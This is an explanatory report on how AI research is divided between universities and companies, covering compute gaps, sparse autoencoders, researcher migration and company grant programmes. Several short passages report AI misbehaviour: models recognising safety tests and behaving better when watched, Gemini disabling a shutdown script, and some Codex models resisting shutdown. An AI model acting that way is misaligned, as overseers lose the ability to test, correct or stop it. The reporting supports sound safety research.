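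An earlier division of labour between universities and Google had disappointing results. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) compares current language models with machine translation after 2005, when a Google researcher presented a system trained on well over a trillion words. University researchers kept developing methods on smaller datasets, often using knowledge of grammar, and Google tested the promising ones at full scale. Google's systems of this type were still essentially tables of phrases when the company retired them. Saphra and colleagues conclude that the academic work on syntax and meaning led to no lasting inventions.

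Here Google did run the checks, and the academic methods still failed. One likely reason is that grammatical knowledge makes up for a shortage of data, and Google had plenty of data. Methods that save computation are more promising because, as Saphra and colleagues note, guarantees about an algorithm's efficiency usually hold at any scale.

### When a lab has to check every small study

Suppose a small study has no value until someone repeats it on a frontier model, and each repetition takes as long as one frontier experiment.

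| Arrangement | New frontier experiments | Checked small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Both split their time evenly, and all studies get a check | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| The academic does only small studies, and the lab researcher checks them all | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| The academic does only small studies, and the lab researcher checks only his own | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Each checks their own studies | 3.75 | 1.15 |

*Monthly totals for the two researchers. In the last three rows, the lab researcher gives a quarter of his month to small studies.*

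Specialising still helps if the lab researcher checks everything. But checking the academic's two studies takes a third of his month, in which he could run two frontier experiments. If he doesn't check them, her month's work is worth nothing. Without his help, she would do better to spend a fifth of the month on small studies and the rest checking them, even though checking is her slowest task. That would give her 0.4 checked studies.

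He has some reason to help her, because checking one of her small studies takes him a sixth of a month, while doing and checking one himself takes half a month. But this saves him time only if he wants an answer to the question she chose.

The table's assumption is too harsh for research on finished models, because academics can repeat many analyses on a large open-weight model without an AI company's help. It is more accurate for claims about training, which academics can rarely test at scale.

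### Whether both sides share results and goals

The totals in the example matter to both researchers only if each can read the other's results. Besiroglu and colleagues list reasons for companies to publish, including recruitment, marketing and stopping competitors from patenting an idea. But companies also have a reason to withhold anything that would help a competitor, so an academic who publishes everything may give a company more than she gets in return.

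Companies also learn from material that outsiders can't see. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by its interpretability team, describes searching transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour. The team found some signs that the model knew it was being tested, and the company's safety report briefly discussed the work. Academics can read the report but can't search the transcripts for anything the team missed.

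Researchers at companies and universities can also read the same evidence differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a divide among interviewees over whether AI will automate AI research. Some lab staff said they had watched objections to AI progress fail year after year. Academics described an environment made sceptical by decades of unmet promises about AI. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

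The argument also holds only if universities and companies value the same knowledge. Besiroglu and colleagues write that academic research often aims at basic knowledge, while company research focuses on capabilities for products. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a survey of the AI literature, similarly associates universities with efficiency, robustness and theory, and companies with large-scale deployment. It calls the two complementary.

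That pattern doesn't show that comparative advantage is at work, because people with different goals would also choose different topics. A company that wants to serve its customers more cheaply gains little from an explanation of modular addition, however quickly an academic produces one.

### Whether the advantages would last

The academic in the example has a comparative advantage in small studies mainly because she has so little compute. If a public programme gave her enough to run three frontier experiments a month instead of half of one, and both researchers split their time evenly, they would together produce 4.5 frontier experiments and 2.5 small studies a month. Specialising would add only a quarter of a small study. If she could run four frontier experiments a month, she would give up two of them for each small study, as the lab researcher does, and neither would have a comparative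 advantage.

Comparative advantage therefore helps academics use their time well while the gap exists, but it is not a reason to keep the gap. Following this advice could even help preserve the gap. An academic who does only small studies uses no frontier compute, so a funder sees no sign in her records that she needs any. She also gets no practice at large training runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues count a shortage of such engineering skill among the causes of the gap.

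Saphra and colleagues argue that such gaps are often temporary. In machine translation, commercial systems led for several years after 2005, but in 2013 a university group with modest hardware clearly won the annual competition for translation into English. The group relied on KenLM, an efficient software library for language modelling. Saphra and colleagues credit the recovery to the efforts of many researchers and say that nobody could have foreseen it in 2005. If everyone outside the companies had moved to problems that didn't need scale, the recovery might not have happened.

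There are reasons to doubt that the same will happen with language models. In translation, each further improvement required twice as much data, and well-funded researchers looked elsewhere for quicker gains. Computing power was also doubling about every two years, which helped everyone else catch up. But the compute used for large language models has been doubling in less than a year, and companies' leading machines have been pulling further ahead of public ones. Academics may keep gaining access to older models without getting any closer to the newest.

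### What researchers have recommended

Several researchers have advised academics on how to respond to the gap, and few of them recommend small models as a speciality. Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), in *Choose Your Weapon*, list strategies including toy problems, small models and analysis of models that companies have released, without ranking them. They warn that toy problems attract less media attention and perhaps less funding, and that researchers can scale down language problems only so far.

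Togelius and Yannakakis use "comparative advantage" differently, to mean academics' freedom to try ideas that probably won't work. They argue that a failed project costs a company money, while an academic can learn from it and has less at stake. They credit all of deep learning to researchers who persisted with neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to expect failure. This advantage comes from having less to lose from failure, so it could survive even if universities had many more GPUs.

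Whether academics really have that freedom depends on their employers. PhD students need first-author papers within a few years, so a failed project can set them back badly. Togelius and Yannakakis therefore want universities to reward attempts that fail, to stop expecting a steady stream of papers at the top conferences, and to avoid making grants a condition of hiring or promotion. They acknowledge that they have permanent posts themselves.

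In Goldblum and colleagues' 2023 interviews, Alex Smola of Boson AI also said it is easier to take risks and study interpretability in universities. Wilson called the roles of companies and universities mostly complementary. He gave the example of a model of molecules. A molecule has no natural "up", so the model should give the same answer however the molecule is turned. Wilson thought researchers should build this property into the model mathematically instead of relying on scale.

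Saphra and colleagues wrote partly in reply to advice that researchers should sidestep scale, and they wanted to help people who care about the problems that large language models address. They recommend work where data is scarcer than compute, such as translation for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. They also recommend work on better ways to evaluate models and on algorithms for hardware that doesn't yet exist. Academics can follow this advice and still study large models, as long as they don't compete on size.

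*Academia x Industry* (2026), a position paper on chip design, advises researchers to work out which tools and innovations will appear anyway and to spend their effort on harder, longer-term problems. This advice is sensible, but academics may find it hard to act on because companies don't announce most of what they are working on.

Advice to interpretability researchers tends to favour studying current models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers critics who doubt that the field is possible or useful. He asks for deeper theory, analysis of phenomena that people care about, and more cases where understanding a model leads to a better one. He warns against choosing only toy problems to illustrate a method "in the hope that someone else will use them for something more impactful", a hope that a strict division of labour relies on.

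But one of Potts's own examples shows that others can build on a finding from a small model. He credits the discovery of induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic had described in a two-layer transformer, with leading to better versions of a different kind of model. However, that finding came from a frontier lab that many people were watching.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage, but it compares interpretability researchers with other safety researchers, not academics with companies. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, names two main strengths of interpretability researchers: experience working with a model's internals and practice in investigating why a model behaved as it did.

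His main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the tests ran, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Nanda adds that nobody could have studied this properly a year earlier, because models did not yet behave that way.

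The team calls on researchers in both companies and universities to take this approach, so it is not proposing a division between them. It holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because findings from these models may be quirks that don't generalise. This judgement is notable because Nanda had himself helped to work out how a toy transformer does modular addition.

The advice partly suits a small budget. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tools in Gemma Scope. It found them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but methods that needed much less compute did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team also supervised projects on smaller, recent models. In one, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the version from before that training.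 The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model begins "Wait" and reconsiders. When the earlier version wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when it should reconsider, the combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team admits that access to frontier models, their training data and plenty of compute affects which projects it chooses. It says it mostly left these considerations out of its advice, which makes the advice less useful to an academic deciding what to leave to companies.

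A reader commenting on the essay rejects this way of choosing problems altogether, arguing that planning around impact and comparative advantage steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. The reader adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. The team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the most important insights, but its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They expect researchers to do too much of it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

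### Who would check what companies claim

In the example, all frontier experiments are interchangeable, but some are valuable because of who runs them. When a company reports that its model is safe, a second experiment by the same company is less convincing than one by an outsider. The lab researcher can run six frontier experiments a month, but none of them would be an independent check. If people need independent checks, the academic has the advantage at the frontier, even when running only one experiment every two months.

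Besiroglu and colleagues worry mainly that the compute gap will reduce outside scrutiny of influential models. They want public funders to direct compute towards work that companies are likely to neglect, including research on the safety and interpretability of large models. They also recommend giving outside auditors controlled access to company systems, so that universities need not do all the checking.

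Web search may show what happens when academics leave a subject to companies. In Goldblum and colleagues' interviews, Lipton recalled that universities did some of the most exciting work on search before Google. Later, academics maintained a body of public knowledge that lagged far behind the companies' own, and many moved on to other subjects. Lipton thought this was fine, because those subjects included neural networks. But academics that far behind are badly placed to judge a company's claims about its product.

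Outside researchers need access to models as well as compute. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. An academic could have run much of this study through a company's service. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted shutdown after the same change. Google DeepMind's team had far more compute than any university, but it wrote that it couldn't really investigate those models because they are closed.

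Academics with limited access can still question weak evidence, as Michaelov and colleagues do for closed models, but pointing out that evidence is missing is weaker scrutiny than producing it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that researchers at poorer universities often depend on the free versions of commercial models, which companies can restrict or withdraw at any time. These researchers would specialise in small models largely because no other work was left to them.

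### What students would learn

A PhD takes several years, so a student who specialises in small models may finish as an expert in questions that larger models have made irrelevant. Saphra and colleagues describe PhD students at the 2005 Google talk who despaired over dissertations that suddenly seemed pointless. Google DeepMind's essay gives another reason to follow new models. Fewer researchers have studied a recently discovered behaviour, so a newcomer is more likely to find something important in it.

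Staying close to the frontier is also risky, since what companies are doing now may go out of date. In translation, one group was using neural networks within the older type of system in 2006, but the idea only began to gain ground almost a decade later. Within a few years, neural networks had replaced the phrase tables at Google. Students who had learned only the dominant method would have had to start again.

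Universities also teach many people who will never train a large model. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), a study of Dutch institutions, reports that models about six months behind the leading commercial models may be good enough for many academic uses if they are reliable, safe or cheaper. It also suggests that students can learn from the weaknesses of limited models, but leaves open what universities owe students whose future employers will use stronger ones.

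For a student of interpretability, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because she can learn careful experimental design by training small models and then test her findings on a much larger open-weight one. A student who wants to study how training shapes large models cannot do this, so a position at a company or time on a public supercomputer may matter more to her than her choice of topic.

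## Who has done what in research on understanding models

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations into interpretable features, has only partly followed the advice that academics specialise in small models and leave the large ones to companies. Researchers outside the frontier labs helped start this line of research, a university group scaled SAEs to a model with 8 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind published some of the strongest evidence against the method.

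### How sparse autoencoders began, 2022–2023

Barez and colleagues trace the method back to neuroscience. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field broke nature photographs into components, using only a few for each image, and found that the components resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and pointed to a precedent in language research, a 2018 paper that produced sparse, readable representations of sentences.

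In a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using SAEs to take features out of superposition. All three then worked at Conjecture, a London start-up. In September 2023 Sharkey and four others, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. None of the five worked for a frontier lab. They used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, the larger of which takes up less than 1 GB of memory.

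Anthropic published its SAE study of a one-layer transformer a few weeks later. Barez and colleagues credit both papers with showing that SAE features are easier to interpret than single neurons. Both papers studied models small enough for a university to use, so a shortage of GPUs did not hold back researchers outside the company at this stage. By May 2024, Cunningham was a coauthor of Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

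### Scaling the method, 2024

Companies did most of the work of scaling up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, at least 2.5 times as many tokens as were used to train any SAE in Google's Gemma Scope. OpenAI released its code and some SAEs for open-weight models, but nobody outside the company can repeat the GPT-4 experiment, because GPT-4 is a closed model.

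Company researchers also corrected a flaw in the original design. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature values instead of the number of active features, because the number gives training no signal about which way to adjust the parameters. Suppose that one feature has a true value of a and the SAE estimates it as z. Training then minimises

(a − z)² + λz

which gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE reports 0.8 for a feature whose true value is 1, so the penalty makes active features look weaker than they are.

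Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating its strength. All eight worked at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's SAEs had no sparsity penalty and kept only the k largest values for each token. These two companies produced the two designs that Barez and colleagues report as most common for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, even though improving an SAE's design doesn't require a frontier model and so would usually be considered work for academics.

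In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs. Later that year it released Gemma Scope, a set of trained SAEs. In the accompanying paper, Lieberum and colleagues explained that the high cost of training a full set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry.

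Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai showed that a university group could also make such a set. Their *Llama Scope* (2024) contains 256 SAEs covering every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with a smaller and a larger SAE for each of four places in each of the 32 layers. Gemma Scope covers about as many places in Gemma 2 9B. Few university groups could make a set this large, but Llama-3.1-8B is well beyond the toy models that academics are thought to concentrate on.

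Academics and company staff also built on each other's designs. Jacob Dunefsky at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia worked with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to develop transcoders, which predict a model component's output from its input, whereas an SAE only rebuilds activations at one place. Anthropic extended transcoders into cross-layer transcoders in 2025, and Google DeepMind then included some of these in Gemma Scope 2.

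### Testing whether the method is useful, 2025

The critical studies tested whether SAEs do anything that simpler methods cannot. At Stanford, Wu, Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well methods detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model's output towards it. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than the SAEs did. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so Google had already done most of the computing needed for the test.

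In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and outputs yes if the total is high enough. The SAE version uses a few SAE feature values instead of the activations. The SAE version did not consistently beat the simpler methods, even in difficult conditions where the researchers expected it to have an advantage.

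In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group described its new results as "substantially more negative" than those in its earlier post on the same question. Part of the reason was that the apparent advantage of some SAE probes shrank when the group added a better version of the ordinary probe, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues. Three of the paper's five authors were at MIT and two were at Google DeepMind.

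At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a practical task, recognising prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get past a model's safety training. To see whether the probes generalised, the team tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks.

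Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

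The SAEs did help in one way, by showing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that this slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by agarriga, treats this announcement as the turning point for the method. But Smith and colleagues write that their probing results alone would not have been enough to change their direction, and they cite negative results from outside groups on steering and on removing knowledge from a model. Academics without a frontier model therefore helped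 change a frontier lab's research priorities.

The team had invested heavily in the method it was criticising, which makes its negative results more credible than praise would have been. It still made Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, at much greater expense than the first Gemma Scope, so it had cut back one kind of SAE research rather than stopped working on SAEs completely.

### Where the method stands in 2026

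*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises doubts about whether SAEs find the features that a model uses. In one experiment, SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. Another experiment fixed part of the SAE at random values and trained only the rest. On a test that used five features at a time, these partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% lower than fully trained ones.

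Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE on the same data with a different random seed often leaves fewer than half of its features the same. A university group can check this on a small model, although each extra seed takes more compute.

Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg argue that much of the disagreement comes from studies that measure different things. A feature might help predict something, or control the model's output, without being part of the model's own calculation. They describe a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the result does not prove that the SAE caused the gap.

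In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues advise that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit exploration, while methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable for a known concept. Google DeepMind's team had reached the same conclusion after a 2025 test, and the two sources are reasonably independent evidence for it.

### Induction heads, a contrasting case

Anthropic found induction heads, which copy earlier text, in its two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, followed these heads through the training of more than 30 models. The heads appeared around the time the models became much better at using information from earlier in a text.

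University researchers provided some of the theory. Nichani, Damian and Lee at Princeton proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) that ordinary training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to develop an induction head on certain artificial sequences. Such a proof needs almost no compute, and a larger model would make it harder.

Academics also used the discovery to design new models, work that companies are usually assumed to do. Potts gives the example of H3, a state space model. This type of language model carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. Fu, Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo found that existing state space models struggled with a synthetic task that an induction head solves easily. They designed H3 to handle the task, then trained hybrids of H3 and attention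 with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

| Role | Sparse autoencoders | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| First discovery | Outside researchers and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Theory | Anthropic's work on superposition, and academics | Princeton |
| Scaling | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Fudan | Anthropic |
| Tools or new designs | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Fudan, Yale, Columbia | Stanford and Buffalo |
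| Criticism | Stanford, MIT, Google DeepMind | No comparable dispute |

*Main contributors named in this section. Other groups also worked on both subjects.*

Compute explains the scaling row best. Only companies had both the chips and the permission to study GPT-4 and Claude from the inside. The other rows have a mix of employers. The two cases are successful, widely noticed lines of research, so they may show more cooperation than a typical topic would.

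### Researchers who move to companies

Cunningham's move to Anthropic was part of a much larger shift of AI researchers into industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers and found that the share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

These figures do not mean that 68% of AI research takes place in companies. Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as industry, which can include hospitals and non-profits. They also classify people by the field they have published in most, so someone who wrote one AI paper as a student and now develops ordinary software may still count as an AI researcher. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

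Publication records alone give very different results. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) studied 60,701 AI researchers through their papers and found that about 90% had spent their whole visible career in academia, while 8% had moved to industry. Researchers who stop publishing after they move disappear from publication records but remain in employment data. The two studies also cover different populations, so method is not the only reason their results differ.

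Akcigit and colleagues also compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another academic job in the same period. By this comparison, three years later those who left were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than if they had stayed in academia. They also had over six times as many patents and earned 63% more.

Higher pay probably explains part of the movement of AI researchers from universities to companies. In 2021, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million a year, roughly five times the $392,000 earned by the top 1% in academia. In 2001, they earned about twice as much. Among academics under 40, the annual rate of moves to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed flat. Access to compute may have attracted them too, but the study does not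 separate its effect from that of salaries and other benefits.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied the careers of 150,000 computer scientists in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. The share of PhD graduates working in academia three years later fell from 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM doubled to 11%. The second figure does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

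Miserocchi and colleagues used ICLR's published reviews to test whether having a paper accepted makes a researcher more likely to move to one of the six firms. They compared researchers whose papers were accepted with those whose papers had similar ratings but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of being at one of the firms by about 3 percentage points a year later and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest among students and postdocs. Companies therefore seem to use academic conferences to find staff, which gives them a reason to keep taking part.

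Many researchers have ties to both universities and companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI academics with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true figures are probably higher, because the data leave out most consulting income. Miserocchi and colleagues report that over 45% of papers at academic AI conferences have at least one industry author, while the Census study puts industry's share of AI papers at 32%. The first figure may be higher partly because it counts every paper that people from industry wrote with academics.

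A division of labour between universities and companies does not split researchers into two fixed groups, because people can hold two posts or change employer. Nanda and academics at Berkeley, for example, figured out how a toy model worked before he led a team at Google DeepMind. Researchers who move to companies bring knowledge of small models with them, but their move leaves fewer academics who could use that knowledge to check the companies' claims.

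### How much companies still publish

Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined one of the six firms were publishing about 57% less after five years than those who took tenure-track jobs, which can lead to permanent university posts. AI papers fell by 46% and papers in other areas of computer science by 65%. They estimate that, because of these moves, about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other papers are published each year.

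That estimate is uncertain because researchers may publish unusually often just before a move to attract an employer, which would make the later fall look larger than it is. Highly cited AI papers became more common among researchers who joined the firms, although highly cited work in other areas declined. Companies may therefore be releasing fewer papers per researcher while remaining influential within AI.

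Neither study shows how company rules have changed since ChatGPT, and the evidence on that is mostly testimony. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that around 2022, companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would look to the public.

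The same person said that researchers avoid projects they don't expect to get permission to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its risks. Both spoke about one company, and neither said how many papers were blocked. Their accounts still matter for the division of labour, because outsiders cannot see which studies company researchers chose not to start.

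SAE research was more open than these accounts suggest. Google DeepMind published papers, SAEs and results that made its own work look less promising. It released some of this only as informal posts, including the negative results, which the team did not think were a good fit for a paper. Informal posts are quick to publish, but no conference reviewers check them first. Interpretability may be unusually open because, like toy-model work, it gives competitors little to copy.

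### Working together and apart

The Transformer article, which appears to date from late 2025, describes academics and independent safety researchers as two communities with different habits. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that most academics regarded AI safety as "very fringe" until recently. In a 2023 post, he wrote that safety researchers outside academia had told him they did not publish at academic conferences because they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, did not know how to write conference papers, and were too busy.

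Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety group Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier. Others share results within days on the Alignment Forum and its parent site LessWrong. Specialists comment quickly there, but people outside the community rarely join in.

Access to models also varies within companies. Krueger said many researchers believe they must join a company to work on the best models, but some company employees in the article report having little more access than academics. The reporting relies on a small number of interviews, and Transformer's main funder also supports many of the safety groups in the article, so it is better evidence that these complaints exist than of how common they are.

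There are also signs of closer cooperation between universities and companies. Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, organised a meeting for academic and industry researchers in August 2025. Potts wrote his essay for that meeting. Barez and colleagues' survey has 27 authors, most of them from universities. Only one lists an affiliation with a frontier lab, Anthropic, and she also lists MIT.

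Some academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gives this complaint some support. Between about 2015 and 2019, years before the first SAE papers, academics popularised probes as a way to study language models. The probes that beat Google DeepMind's SAEs in 2025 were a version of the same tool.

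## How company money and compute shape academic research

Companies also influence academics who stay at universities. They give these academics money, chips and free use of commercial models, write papers with them, and publish models that anyone can download. This support is common in AI research, and its clearest effect is probably on which models academics study. There is less evidence that it changes the questions they ask, and hardly any on what it stops them from publishing.

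### Selection, direction and silence

If academics who receive grants from a company study its model more often than other academics do, the grants may have led them to switch to that model, or the company may have picked people who already studied it, which is a selection effect.

Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the award can separate the two.

| | Share of papers on the company's model, before | Share two years later | Change |
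|---|---|---|---|
| Successful applicants | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Unsuccessful applicants | 30% | 35% | +5 points |

*Invented figures.*

Two years after the grant, the two groups differ by 25 points. They already differed by 10 points beforehand because of selection, so the estimated effect of the grant is 15 points. This estimate assumes that the gap would have stayed at 10 points without the grant, which may be wrong if the company funds people who are already moving towards its products. The assumption is safer if the comparison includes only applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant.

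A third effect is self-censorship, which this comparison would miss because an academic who drops a study that might embarrass her sponsor leaves no paper to count. Researchers could look for it by matching funded proposals with the papers that followed, or by asking grant holders anonymously what they had decided not to publish. They could also check whether sponsored academics report fewer faults in a company's model than independent ones who run the same tests.

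Outsiders rarely have the data to measure how company money and compute affect academic research. Amazon announces who wins its awards, but a before-and-after comparison also requires knowing who applied and was rejected, and companies normally keep those names private.

### Grants of computing time

The programme with the fewest conditions is Google's *TPU Research Cloud*, which gives researchers free use of a cluster of more than 1,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google doesn't set research topics, but it expects participants to share their results in forms such as papers, code or blog posts, give feedback on the chips, and follow its AI principles. Anyone can apply, according to Google's *FAQ*, but the allocation is temporary, and participants pay for storage and the ordinary computers that control the TPUs.

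NVIDIA's March 2026 *Call for Proposals* on AI training offers full-time faculty up to 30,000 H100 GPU-hours, with at most eight GPUs running at once. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the maximum award is worth about $82,000. The hours expire after six months, so a group would have to keep all eight GPUs busy for about 86% of that time to use all 30,000.

Projects supported by NVIDIA that use AI models must include the company's own, such as its Nemotron models, "wherever possible". Other projects must make extensive use of its software. NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* on inference and agents has the same rule and covers explainability, jailbreaks and other safety topics, so the rule applies to many of the people who study how models work. NVIDIA also asks recipients to report their publications and code, and considers any failure to report when making later awards.

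Amazon's largest programme, *Build on Trainium*, also promotes the company's own hardware. It provides $110 million in credits for research on Trainium, Amazon's chip for training AI models. One recent round, part of an announcement of 34 recipients, supported work on responsible AI (Amazon). Recipients will publish papers on their work, and Amazon asks them to release their code.

These programmes can influence research through the hardware they provide, even when academics choose their own questions. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that the ten GPU types reported most often in foundation-model papers are all made by NVIDIA. A group that accepts Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips may therefore have to adapt its code before its first experiment. In return, the companies get software that runs on their chips and researchers who know how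 to use them.

### Cash and model credits

Amazon gives its research awards as unrestricted gifts that academics can spend as they like, with awards of $50,000 to $80,000 listed for spring 2026 (University at Albany's *Amazon Science*). Amazon keeps no rights to the resulting work, and in autumn 2025 it also offered cloud credits, capped at $40,000 to $250,000 depending on the research area (UCF's *Call for proposals*).

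Companies impose more limits on academic research when choosing which proposals to fund than after making an award. Under the rules for its 2024 academic awards, Google accepted proposals only in areas it had listed, and scored them partly on how well they matched its own research interests. It placed no legal requirements on recipients of unrestricted gifts, but required recipients of awards tied to a particular product to release their software.

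In 2026, Google asked academics for proposals on quantum computing. Tel Aviv University's *Google Academic Research Awards (GARA)* lists two calls, both on quantum topics, with awards of $100,000 for one year. An academic who studies language models could not easily change fields to win one, so she would go without the money.

Companies that sell access to closed models often give academics credits instead of cash. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for its publicly available models. Applicants need a post at a university or other research organisation, or a research role at a nonprofit, and OpenAI is especially interested in those with little money. It suggests topics such as alignment and misuse and welcomes others, but its reviewers judge whether each proposal fits the programme's priorities, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

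Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes a similar scheme for safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. The scheme covers Anthropic's standard models but not its non-public ones.

OpenAI's larger programme is mainly about using AI in other fields. *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) announced $50 million in grants, compute and model access for 15 institutions, an average of about $3.3 million each. Examples include diagnosing rare diseases faster at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital and transcribing old texts at Oxford. MIT is the main exception, since its students and staff can use the support to train and fine-tune their own models. The announcement includes no rules on topics or publication.

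OpenAI has also offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Neither programme is likely to have much effect on research into how models work. They may matter more in other sciences, where free access could make a company's model the standard tool.

### Fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows Program supports individual researchers for four months, usually to work on AI safety. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, a mentor from its staff and about $15,000 a month for compute. Over four months, that comes to about $67,000 in stipend and $60,000 in compute.

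Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship do not need research experience, but they must be able to program in Python and have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Fellows choose projects that fit the company's research priorities, which include interpretability and deliberately building misaligned models to study them. They aim to produce a public result such as a paper, and more than 80% of earlier fellows produced one.

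Anthropic looks for fellowship applicants who would be interested in a full-time role there, and it has offered one to more than 40% of earlier fellows. The programme is therefore partly a way to recruit. It strongly favours people who already want to do the work that Anthropic funds, so a fellow's later career is poor evidence that the fellowship changed her interests.

### Which models sponsored researchers can study

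Company support pays for much larger models than most academics can otherwise use, but almost never for the inside of the sponsor's best model.

| Programme | Models it supports | Can researchers read activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU Research Cloud | No stated limit | Yes, in open-weight models and their own |
| NVIDIA grants | NVIDIA's wherever possible | Yes, in open-weight models and their own |
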